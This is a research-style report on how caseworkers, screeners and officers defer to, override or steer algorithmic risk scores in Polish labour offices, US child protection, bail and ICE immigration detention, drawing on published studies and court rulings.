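Homeless people provide a clearer case. The program listed 22 possible answers about what made it difficult to take up work, and homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors ticked whatever seemed closest. One chose "too much competition" if the person's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Others asked whether the person also had a problem that was on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to decide on profile III first and make sure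 the homeless person ended up there, whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't specify how the counsellor did this, and their description fits a formal change of profile at least as well as a choice of answers.

Their 2022 article gives more general support, since it found that staff worked around the algorithm "without overtly correcting it". Niklas also reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker expected. This evidence is not fully independent, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Niklas did the Panoptykon research together and the 2018 article reuses its data.

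None of this research directly documents counsellors learning which answers led to which profile. But they had an unusually good opportunity to learn this, because they entered the answers and saw the resulting profile minutes later. One short-staffed office did this for 60 to 70 people a day. Counsellors could have noticed which sorts of answers tended to lead to profile III without knowing the points. Even some jobseekers learned to do this. Flaszyńska describes how the questionnaire began to circulate online, and how some people chose answers that would put them in profile III so that the office would lose interest in them. After the 2016 court ruling, counsellors could also have looked up the points instead of inferring the rule from past outputs.

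A counsellor who did infer which answers led to which profile had an informal rulebook. It would count as a learned criterion, like the benefits officer's wariness of people who move house, but it concerns what to type rather than whom to refuse. The counsellor's aim can come from elsewhere. Nothing in the program suggested that homeless people belonged in profile III, and the algorithm's outputs could only have taught a counsellor how to get them there. There is also little sign of a shared office rule, since counsellors described different ways of handling the same problem.

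Staff had motives to steer the profiling in either direction. Labour offices received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, if many of the people they helped found work. One manager told staff to "pick raisins", meaning to invest in the jobseekers most likely to succeed. A counsellor called it "a big plus" that people in profile III needed only a short visit from time to time, which left more time for others. Neither said they chose answers to steer the result.

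Steering did not necessarily make the profiles worse, because the formula had never measured anyone's chances of employment. A counsellor who read out the hidden answers may also have given a confused jobseeker a fairer interview. Some child protection caseworkers have likewise adjusted a child welfare assessment to reach the result they thought right. Unlike a formal override, however, steering leaves no justification on file that somebody can check.

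### What a 1% override rate can hide

In this invented example, a labour office profiles 100 jobseekers.

| What the counsellor does | Jobseekers | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the profile without having influenced it | 84 | No override |
| Rephrases questions to get a particular profile, then accepts it | 15 | No override |
| Formally changes the profile | 1 | Override |

The office's recorded override rate is 1%, but its counsellors intervened in 16% of cases. Another office where counsellors changed one profile and steered nobody would have the same record. If the ministry stopped asking for justifications, counsellors in the first office might make all 16 changes openly. The override rate would then rise from 1% to 16%, even though they intervened no more often than before.

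The share of interviews that counsellors steered is unknown and may have been small. Four-minute interviews left little time for careful rephrasing, so many counsellors probably just accepted what the program proposed. The ministry could have checked for steering by having a second counsellor repeat a random sample of interviews without knowing the first result. Some differences would have been honest disagreements about what a jobseeker meant. But if the results for one counsellor's clients kept shifting in the same direction when someone else interviewed them, that would have suggested steering.

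The ministry maintained in 2015 that the algorithm had significantly reduced the variation between employees' decisions. The algorithm did make the scoring uniform, but the answers it scored could still vary. Poland's supreme audit office found in a 2019 report, summarised by Flaszyńska, that in most of the labour offices it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions and there were doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers. It warned that this could lead to the wrong profile. Two people in the same situation could therefore get different profiles even if neither counsellor was trying to influence the result.

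### The Constitutional Tribunal's ruling

Civil society groups and the data protection authority had criticised the system's secrecy and its handling of personal data before it launched, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. In its October 2015 report, the Panoptykon Foundation (2016) added that the criteria, which included disability and place of residence, led to discrimination. In December 2016 the ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the rules. The application challenged the legal basis for processing jobseekers' data and the lack of an adequate appeal against a profile.

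In a unanimous ruling on 6 June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) found the provision on data unconstitutional (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). Parliament had let a ministerial regulation determine which personal data the offices would use for profiling, but the constitution requires a statute for this. The Tribunal rejected the other main complaint, holding that the law did not have to provide a separate appeal against a profile. In a later decision, however, it notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the procedure for setting profiles.

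The judgment therefore depended on which kind of legal act contained the rules about data. It did not decide whether the profiles were accurate or whether counsellors exercised any real discretion over them. The second question mattered legally because, as *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (Kuba and Staszewska, 2022) explains, Polish data protection law until May 2018 generally prohibited a final decision on a person's case based solely on computer processing of their data. The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill abolishing profiling, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, still described the counsellor as the person who made the final decision. Legally, counsellors made the final decision on every profile, including the more than 99% that they had left unchanged in the early figures.

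### What replaced the profiles

The Tribunal gave parliament 12 months before the provision lapsed. An act of 26 April 2019 abolished profiling from 15 June, just as that period ended. Labour offices could then offer any form of help to anyone. They had to prepare an individual action plan for each person within 60 days of registration and contact them at least once every 60 days.

The questionnaire remained available as an optional aid. According to Flaszyńska, the ministry removed the references to profiling, added new questions and allowed counsellors to write answers in their own words. Offices no longer had to calculate a score, but the ministry left the formula for the two scales unchanged to keep the measurements reliable, so counsellors who wanted the old scores could still get them.

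In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 labour offices whether they could still identify people who were far from the labour market, and how. All 317 that replied said the end of profiling had not affected their ability to do so. One office had introduced its own letters: A for the former profile I, B and C for the former profile II, and D for the former profile III. Another office marked active people with an A and people far from the labour market with a B.

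The first office is the closest case so far to staff keeping a tool's patterns after the tool is gone. Its staff still shared categories that came from the program, though the law no longer required them. However, the three profiles had also been legal categories for five years, so the office may have been keeping the old statute's vocabulary more than rules learned from the algorithm. It had also split profile II in two, which suggests that staff were adapting the scheme to their own experience. Flaszyńska doesn't report the most important detail, which is how staff chose a letter. They could have been running the old questionnaire and following its output, or applying a criterion they had learned, if they could recognize a D from a short conversation.

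Unlike profile III, a "D" did not exclude anyone from training, but it could still affect how much attention a person received. Under the old system, counsellors met some people in profile III only twice a year and some in profile II as often as once a week. Flaszyńska quoted only a few of the replies and had not asked about the old categories, so other offices may have kept using them without saying so.

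## Child protection and bail scores that staff often set aside

Research on American child protection agencies and courts is the strongest evidence against the idea that officials who work with a score gradually come to follow it. Child protection workers in Douglas County, Colorado, saw a computer's assessment of many of their cases, but their decisions had no measurable relation to it. Polish counsellors, by contrast, accepted almost every profile their program proposed.

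When a teacher, doctor or relative reports that a child may be in danger, the child protection agency decides whether to investigate the family. Staff call this screening a report in or out. They often have only vague information to go on. Screening out the wrong report can leave a child with an abuser, while a needless investigation is intrusive and frightening for the family. Some counties therefore show staff a risk score from 1 to 20. In the Colorado counties described here, the score estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. A program calculates it from records of the family's past contact with public services, not from the new report.

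### Agreement and influence

A score's influence is the difference it makes to how often staff investigate. Suppose staff investigate 82 of 100 reports when they see a high score, and 80 of 100 similar reports when they see no score. Their 82% agreement with the score could be mistaken for deference, but seeing it raised the investigation rate by only two percentage points.

Even the two-point increase is a net figure. Staff might have added two families to the 80 they would have investigated anyway, or added twelve and dropped ten. The rate would be the same, but the score would have changed many more decisions in the second case.

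Researchers can't rerun a meeting without the score, so they need other ways to estimate its effect on decisions. They can withhold the score from randomly chosen cases, or compare cases just above and just below the point at which a warning appears. When a fault causes wrong scores to be displayed, they can check whether decisions followed the errors. These methods all tell researchers more than an agreement rate does, but each can miss a criterion that staff have already learned from past scores.

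### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of staff discussions, whereas most studies have to infer what staff made of a score from the decisions they recorded. Douglas County had randomly given some screening teams access to a new score and agreed to film the meetings. The transcripts cover 41 meetings and 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history and the new allegation and reached a provisional view before looking at the score.

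When the score matched their view, staff said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no one criticising a score that agreed with the team. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores, but scores in the middle annoyed them. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as "useless", because the team had to decide whether to investigate.

When a score conflicted with their own judgment, staff usually found reasons to discount it. They argued that the program gave too much weight to old records or to certain risk factors, such as alcohol, and that it didn't account for the family's present situation. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the family's earlier problems. These objections were often reasonable, since the program didn't use the new allegation to calculate the score.

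A high score changed the decision only twice. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After the team saw a score of 16, one member urged the others to reconsider because the evidence about the child's cuts was ambiguous. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues responsible for that report and proposed a joint investigation.

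Across the transcripts, reports with higher scores were no more likely to lead to an investigation. The wider Douglas County trial, which covered many more reports, found that teams with the score investigated slightly more high-risk cases. The score therefore had some influence, but staff were far from deferring to it automatically.

The filming could have made staff more careful than usual, although they joked and chatted freely on camera. The county had also only just introduced the tool, which is a bigger limitation. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the material. An informal rulebook would need time to form, so although the transcripts are strong evidence that staff did not defer to the score at the start, they are much weaker evidence of what staff would do after five years.

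### Whether "only extremes count" is an unwritten rule

The teams repeatedly disregarded middle scores, though no policy required it. This looks like an unwritten rule, and a somewhat sensible one, because the risk of removal rose only moderately across the middle of the scale. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, while those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but staff discussed only the score, so they may have formed the habit without using the figures that justified it.

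However, this is a rule about when to rely on the tool, like the British visa allocators' habit of ignoring the "non-complex" label for certain application centres. It doesn't specify which families to investigate, and nobody can apply it without a score, so it isn't a learned criterion. There is also little evidence that it was a shared office rule. The researchers could not follow individual workers from one meeting to the next, and no one in the published exchanges corrects a colleague for taking a score of 12 seriously. Anyone who has to turn a 20-point scale into a yes or no might discount middle scores without learning it from colleagues.

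Staff had also begun to work out how the program scored families, and some teams made a game of guessing the score before they looked. One worker said that a report with 29 earlier entries was bound to score high. Reports that arrived after 5 p.m. sometimes had no score, and teams speculated about what it would have been. The Toronto nurse could similarly anticipate her hospital's model's output.

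Child protection staff don't seem to have adopted the algorithm's pattern as their own. One worker was surprised by a score but said it didn't really change their mind. Staff used what they knew about the program mainly to explain why it was wrong, and some of their beliefs about it were mistaken, such as that parents' criminal records raised the score. It seems a person can learn to predict an algorithm's outputs without accepting them as reasons, and only someone who accepts them as reasons has learned a criterion from the algorithm.

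### Withholding the score at random

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a trial in another Colorado county that directly measured the scores' influence. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to have a visible score or none. The same screening teams handled both groups. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one, so they were looking at the scores.

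Teams investigated about the same share of children at every level of risk, whether or not they saw the score. There are good reasons for such a pattern. State law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family had no history and therefore a low score. The agency had also already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

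So the score had almost no influence by the usual test of deference. But children in families whose score staff could see later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the other group. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in this group, compared with 6% in the other. The teams investigated the same number of families but chose different ones, as in the case where staff add twelve and drop ten.

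Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. With the score available, staff wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score may have summed up a long and disorganised history, leaving staff more time to ask what was new. This explanation is tentative. The fall in injury admissions also narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, although a broader index of harm meets it. When a temporary outage hid the scores of some families in the visible group, their children did about as well as those in the group without scores, which supports the view that seeing the score made the difference.

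The trial also found one change that resembles deference to low scores. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. The gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. If the change is real, the low scores led staff to correct a suspicion they already had.

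One weakness of the design is that the same people decided cases with and without the score, so anything they learned from it could also have changed how they treated families without one. The trial would then have underestimated the score's influence. Grimon and Mills checked for this by comparing the benefit across four periods of the trial. It was similar in the first three and disappeared in the last, when there was little time left for hospital visits to show up in the data. Staff said they had not consciously changed how they handled families without a score. Both findings are some evidence against learning, but the estimates for each period are imprecise, and laboratory participants have failed to notice how much an algorithm changed their judgment.

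### A warning at 18 in Allegheny County

From August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a score based on two predictions, one of removal from home and one of another report about the same child. The screen showed the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. If any child's removal score reached 18, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still screen out the report with a supervisor's approval. A family could have a displayed score of 20 without the mark if the 20 came from the prediction of another report.

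In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared decisions before and after the tool's launch. They left out calls that staff were required to investigate, and recalculated the scores the tool would have given reports from before the launch.

| Removal score | Investigated before the tool | Investigated after |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 65% | 77% |
| Below 18 | 61% | 49% |

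After the launch, staff agreed with the default to investigate in 77% of high-scoring reports, 12 points more than before, but they would probably have investigated most of these families anyway. Other changes in the county could have contributed to the increase, though a gradual trend is unlikely because investigation rates were stable between 2015 and the first half of 2016. The county could investigate only a limited number of families, so investigating more of those with high scores meant investigating fewer of the others.

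The increase came mainly at the mark. Apart from the mark's effect, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear sign that each extra point on the scale counted for more after the launch than before it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that among reports that carried the mark, the exact score no longer made a clear difference to the decision. Staff therefore seem to have partly deferred to an official, written default that took effort to override, rather than to an informal rule. The software did not force the decision, because a supervisor could allow an exception.

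Nearly a quarter of the high-scoring reports still went uninvestigated. Departing from the algorithm took extra work in both Poland and Allegheny County, but staff in Allegheny County did it far more often. They also had more time. A call took 25 to 35 minutes from the first question to the finished report, while the average profiling interview in Poland lasted about five minutes. An official who has spent half an hour on a family has more information to weigh against the score, and getting the supervisor's approval adds relatively little work.

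### When a fault produced wrong scores

For more than two years, some of Allegheny County's scores were wrong and staff didn't know. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but researchers could use the exceptions to study whether staff followed the mistakes.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake. If staff had relied on the display alone, the rates would have been the same whether it was right or wrong. These rates are lower than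 those in the table because this earlier analysis selected and counted cases differently.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff could recognise and correct many mistakes. Staff could still look up the right information in the county's records. But they could have produced this result without realising that a score was wrong. The fault hid the history of families who had one, so a worker who ignored the score and read the file would also have investigated those families more often. The finding shows that staff did not defer blindly to the score, but it does not show that anyone was checking the algorithm.

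Staff were also better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff investigated families whose scores were too low about 12 percentage points more often than correctly scored families, but investigated families whose scores were too high only about 4 points less often. In the 2022 analysis, reports that carried the mark by mistake were somewhat more likely to lead to an investigation than similar reports without it. Fogliato and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias, but the estimate is imprecise.

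The imbalance probably arose partly because staff feared missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit, so a high score could sway them even when it was wrong. In other jobs the imbalance can run the other way. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier study of judges in Maryland, whose official sentencing recommendations sometimes contained human errors. The judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An average rate of agreement would hide the fact that people in both settings accepted some errors more readily than others.

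### Staff who had never worked without the score

Many of the staff who coped with Allegheny County's wrong scores had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newcomers would do as well. Staff who learn to judge families only with a score in view might rely on it more or come to assess risk the way the tool does.

Cheng and Chouldechova compared how senior and junior screeners responded to the score, using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019. The 11 senior screeners had worked both before and after the launch, and the 16 junior ones had started after it. Another 49 people worked as temporary screeners. Among otherwise similar reports, a score five points higher was associated with an increase in the chance of investigation of about 4 percentage points for senior screeners and about 5.5 for junior ones. Senior screeners also investigated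 more families overall, whatever the score.

The difference in agreement between the groups is small. Juniors might have given the displayed score more weight or learned from it which families to worry about. Supervisors also sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could have affected the comparison. Only a test with the score hidden could separate these explanations. Still, juniors made up for the wrong scores about as well as seniors did, which answers part of the earlier question, since they must have been looking at something besides the display.

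This matters more as longer-serving staff leave. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that American child welfare caseworkers average less than two years in their positions. If hotline teams are similar, most of a county's screeners will never have done the job without a score a few years after the county adopts one. The county will also have lost the easiest comparison group for finding out what screeners learned from the score.

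### An influence that fades

Because of a technical limitation, screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to study decisions from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of lower-risk families and moved some others to a less formal assessment. The effects shrank over time, even though staff consulted the score more often.

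Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either started ignoring the score or internalised it. Only the second would make the score an informal rulebook, but either would close the gap between morning and afternoon. The invented figures below show the share of low-scoring reports that staff investigate.

| | Morning, score visible | Afternoon, no score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40% | 40% |
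| In the first months | 30% | 40% |
| Later, if staff stop heeding the score | 40% | 40% |
| Later, if staff have learned its pattern | 30% | 30% |

The gap is zero in the last two rows, so a researcher who looks only at the gap will conclude that the score no longer matters. To find a learned criterion, the researcher has to check whether afternoon decisions differ from those made before the tool arrived.

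The county's records were not good enough for this, because the timestamps were so unreliable that the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period. After the launch, the two sessions also differed in ways unrelated to the score, such as how many reports came from doctors. These problems weaken the main findings as well as any conclusion about learning. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff could have learned much, since most staff screened reports only a few times a month. By that reasoning, staff who see a program's outputs all day, like the visa officers in Croydon, are the most likely to learn its pattern.

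The county displayed scores in colours ranging from green for the lowest to red for the highest. Staff had no instructions on how to respond to a colour, but Haim and Vaithianathan tested whether they treated a change of colour as advice. They compared reports whose underlying probabilities were just below and just above each boundary. Investigations increased where orange became red, although the families on either side were nearly identical, so staff may have read red as a recommendation. But most of the other boundaries had no clear effect, and at the lowest one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell as the category rose. One increase in the expected direction across four boundaries is only modest evidence that staff deferred to the colours.

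Researchers disagree about whether agencies should want staff to follow the score more closely. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals better than staff decisions did, and suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring cases by default unless the team gives reasons for overriding the score. Grimon and Mills estimated that staff who had the score did better than a rule of simply investigating the highest-scoring children. Haim and Vaithianathan judged success by removals, which favors a score built to predict them. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which come closer to measuring the harm the agency is trying to prevent.

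### National figures and "routinized deference"

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper by Wu, is much more pessimistic. It compares counties before and after they adopted predictive screening tools, using national child protection data from 2010 to 2023. The number of investigations did not rise after adoption, but investigators substantiated about 15% fewer allegations, meaning they less often concluded that abuse or neglect had taken place. The average investigation also took about a week longer.

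According to Wu, staff under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation, then check it and handle exceptions instead of analysing each case. If they send investigators to families with high scores but weak allegations, fewer investigations will confirm abuse. The decline occurred only in reports from professionals, such as teachers and doctors, which usually contain the best information. This is consistent with staff giving too little weight to good evidence in the reports.

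But the data record what happened to families, not whether a worker looked at the score or what the worker would have decided without it. Suppose a county investigates 1,000 families and substantiates 200 allegations before it adopts a tool, then 170 afterwards. Staff might have followed high scores to the wrong families, or the county might have moved 30 less serious cases to an informal track that does not require a formal finding. The national figures would be the same either way. The second explanation is realistic because the western county had such a track, and access to the score seems to have sent more families to it. A county that adopts a tool may be retraining its staff or changing its standard of proof at the same time.

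The local evidence doesn't fit Wu's explanation well either. In Allegheny County, the share of investigated families whom the agency accepted for services rose from 14% to 17% after the tool arrived. In the randomised trial, investigators found more injured children, and teams did not send investigators to high-scoring families more often. These results come from two counties and use different measures of a useful investigation, so they don't refute a national pattern. Wu's data also cover many more places and a longer period than the Douglas County transcripts. Deference may be more common in overworked agencies that don't invite researchers in.

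National data could test the explanation better if they included the scores. Under routinized deference, investigations should shift towards high-scoring families after adoption, and those families should account for the fall in substantiated cases. Without the scores, *Routinized Deference* shows that something changed in the counties that adopted these tools and offers deference as one possible cause.

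### Scores used to justify a decision

Staff can use a score to defend a decision even when the score didn't change it. One Douglas County worker told colleagues that if the score supported their decision, "you're good". Another team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score". Staff who expect such a review have a reason to mention the score when it supports their decision and to prepare an excuse when it doesn't.

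Staff who fill in an assessment themselves can also change their answers to get the score they want. In an ethnography of child welfare work, Saxena and Guha describe staff who called one assessment "basically policy" but still adjusted its scores. If an agency treats the score as the only acceptable reason for a decision, a worker who disagrees with the score may find it easier to change the answers, as some Polish counsellors did, than to argue for an exception. Staff have less room to do this with the scores in Allegheny County and Colorado, because a program calculates them from existing records.

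Bail decisions raise the same problem. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the person will commit another crime or fail to return to court. Simulations had suggested that such scores could sharply reduce the number of people in jail. In practice the reductions were small or absent, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute largely to wide differences in how far judges followed the scores.

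Judges also seem to have followed recommendations selectively. Cheng and Chouldechova summarise a study by the economist Alex Albright of bail in Kentucky, where a low or moderate score came with a default recommendation. Judges in counties with larger white populations were more likely to accept the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, the default was release without a money payment, and judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The pattern suggests that race, or something closely related to it, affected which recommendations judges chose to follow.

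Because judges cite scores selectively, the reasons in a court record are a poor guide to how much the scores influenced decisions. Suppose a judge would detain the same 30 of 100 defendants with or without seeing their scores. Twenty of the 30 have high scores, and the judge cites those scores as a reason for detention. The other ten have low scores, and the judge cites the seriousness of the charge and doesn't mention the score. Someone who reads the 30 decisions will think that the scores led to 20 detentions, although they led to none.

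The record could still affect later decisions. A new judge who reads those cases to learn how the court works will find 20 in which a high score counted as a reason for detention and none in which a low score counted as a reason against detention. If the judge starts to follow that pattern, the court will have a new rule drawn from decisions that the score never influenced.

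## Immigration detention in the United States: staff practice written into software

Child protection teams in Colorado could disregard a score without affecting how the program calculated the next one. But at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports migrants, officers disagreed with a tool's recommendations so often that headquarters changed its scoring. Headquarters later stopped the tool from recommending release, and officers then released about half as many people.

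The Risk Classification Assessment is a tool that recommends whether to detain someone while ICE pursues a deportation case against them. ICE piloted it in 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013, to guide decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. The Supreme Court has accepted such detention as a way to prevent danger or flight, but not as a punishment, and officials promised that the tool would tie detention to those two risks. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring from internal documents they obtained after more than six years of requests and litigation.

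### How the tool reached a recommendation

An officer first recorded whether the person was ill, pregnant or otherwise vulnerable. The program checked whether the law made detention mandatory, then calculated a public safety score and a flight score. The public safety score came mostly from criminal records. An offence usually added 2 to 7 points, with fewer for older convictions. A drunk-driving charge added 7, as many as a homicide, even if no court had convicted the person. The flight score depended largely on an interview. Having no stable address added 2 points, for example, while having a spouse or child who was a US citizen subtracted 2.

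The program converted each score into a low, medium or high rating and combined the two ratings. The table shows the first version. Bond is money a person pays as security to leave detention until the case ends.

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, with bond |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, with bond |
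| High flight risk | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond |

The tool recommended detention without bond for people with certain criminal grounds for deportation and for those who had returned after an earlier deportation, regardless of their scores.

The officer could record an objection, but a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors could override any recommendation if they typed an explanation. They didn't need to explain their decision when the result was "supervisor to determine", because the tool had made no recommendation.

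### Changing the scores to fit the officers

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. Evans and Koulish give figures for the recommendations and the supervisors' decisions at that time.

| | Recommended by the tool | Decided by supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Left to the supervisor | 20% | – |

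Supervisors released more people than the tool recommended, presumably because it had left a fifth of the cases to them. But they also denied bond far more often than it recommended. Even if they had denied bond to everyone in that fifth, the share denied bond would have reached only 67%, so they must also have denied bond to many people for whom the tool had recommended it.

The most common overrides concerned expedited removal, a fast procedure without a court hearing. The tool recommended bond in these cases, but supervisors refused it. By August 2013 ICE had reprogrammed the tool to automatically recommend detention without bond. This change may have corrected an error more than it accommodated staff habit, since Evans and Koulish count expedited removal as a form of mandatory detention.

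Drunk driving is a better example of local practice. The tool calculated bond by adding the two scores and multiplying by $1,000, so someone with one drunk-driving charge and a flight score of 2 would get a recommended bond of $9,000. But some field offices detained everyone with such a charge, and others set a standard bond of $25,000. In roughly 30% of drunk-driving cases, supervisors changed a recommendation of bond to detention without bond. The tool's designers planned to check the scores against ICE policy and change them if necessary, rather than ask the offices to give up their rules.

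In January 2014 ICE revised the scoring. It told field offices in a memo that it wanted to bring the tool closer to its priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" officers were making, and that it expected fewer overrides. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked the new scores against evidence of who absconded or committed crimes after release.

The revision made the tool more lenient in some respects. It began to recommend release for people with low danger and medium flight risk, and gave more weight to some family ties. But a criminal record now counted for more. In an invented example, ICE arrests a man after a traffic charge. He has one traffic conviction from three years ago, entered the country illegally in 2005, has a lawyer, and has lived for a year at the same address with his daughter, a US citizen.

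| Scoring in force from | Danger score | Flight score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | −3 (low) | Release |

The man's danger rating rose in 2014 only because ICE had lowered the upper limit for "low" from 4 points to 3. A supervisor who wanted to detain him no longer had to override anything or explain why. If an office had always detained such people, its override rate would have fallen even though its decisions had not changed. As in the Polish labour offices, a low override rate could hide what staff were doing.

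Politics shaped the 2015 version more than staff habits did. President Obama had told ICE to focus on serious criminals and recent arrivals. The tool stopped counting minor traffic offences and added 14 points to the flight score for illegal entry after 1 January 2014, which was normally enough for a high rating whatever the person's family ties. ICE also stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone.

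Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, examined 454,891 decisions under the three versions. The share of people whom ICE detained without bond rose from 73% under the first to 78% under the second and 92% under the third. The tool can't account for all of this increase, because the people in custody had also changed. By the third period, very few of those whom ICE could lawfully have released were in full court proceedings.

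The drunk-driving rules were field office practices that influenced the software, just as Dutch staff's belief that people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes influenced the Dutch software. Because the rules did not come from an algorithm's outputs, they were not informal rulebooks.

### After the release recommendation disappeared

In early 2017 the tool still recommended release for people with low ratings for both danger and flight risk. Koulish and Evans report that supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with a low danger rating in February and almost 40% in May. On 5 June ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone, and the override rate fell sharply.

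Koulish and Evans conclude that officers had trained the algorithm through their overrides. *The Human Factor*, by Koulish and Ernesto Calvo, also links ICE's edits to the circumstances in which officers worked. But the new Trump administration wanted arrests regardless of risk, so officers and headquarters may have been responding to the same political signal. Overrides also fell partly because an officer who detains everyone never has to override a recommendation to detain.

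Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions made shortly before and after 5 June. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. This estimate reflects the combined effect of several changes, because ICE had also altered the flight scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so that the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

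Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, although these now covered people for whom the old version would have recommended release or referral to a supervisor. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Hausman suggests that officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because, unlike judges who set bail, they answer to a superior.

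This is strong evidence that staff deferred to the tool, but not that the software constrained their final decision. ICE had limited what the tool could recommend, but the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, and staff could still release anyone the law allowed them to release. The Intercept (2020) overstated the limit when it reported that the software had been set up to offer only detention. There is also no evidence that officers learned a criterion from the tool, because nobody tested how they would have decided without it.

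Officers who were already detaining everyone had nothing to change in June 2017, so the fall in releases must have come from colleagues who had been releasing people. If overrides prompted the software change, the software spread some officers' habits to others without anyone teaching them a rule. However, the evidence that staff practice shaped the software and the evidence that the software changed decisions come from separate revisions. The 2014 memo documents staff practice entering the scores, while Hausman's estimate shows the software changing decisions in 2017. He describes the 2017 revision as a policy choice by ICE.

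### Software that orders an examiner's reasoning

ICE's tool recommends a decision, whereas the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) limits how officials reason. Examiners must use eCAT for initial decisions on disability benefits. In the opinion article *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, data scientist Talbert (2026) describes how it takes them through the five steps that regulations require, in a fixed order and with set fields to fill in. The program then produces the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

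In version 9.0 the agency blocked examiners from using rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The rule belongs to a set that matches a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity with an answer, disabled or not disabled. When a rule "directs" the decision, the examiner adopts that answer. Examiners can't lift the software's block for an individual claimant, even if they think rule 204.00 settles the case.

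Whether the update changed the law is less clear. Talbert argues that the agency altered how a regulation worked without amending it. But he reports that the update was meant to stop examiners from using the rule "inadvertently", which suggests the agency already considered this use a mistake. He gives no figures for how many decisions changed.

More generally, he is concerned that if the program has no place for a legitimate line of reasoning, the official explanation will omit it. A judge then can't tell whether the examiner considered and rejected that reasoning or never had the option to use it.

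### When a practice needs public notice

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a US federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting a rule that binds people. Courts look at a practice's effect as well as its label. If an agency calls something guidance but its officials have no real freedom to depart from it, a court may find that it is binding in practice and that the agency should have consulted the public.

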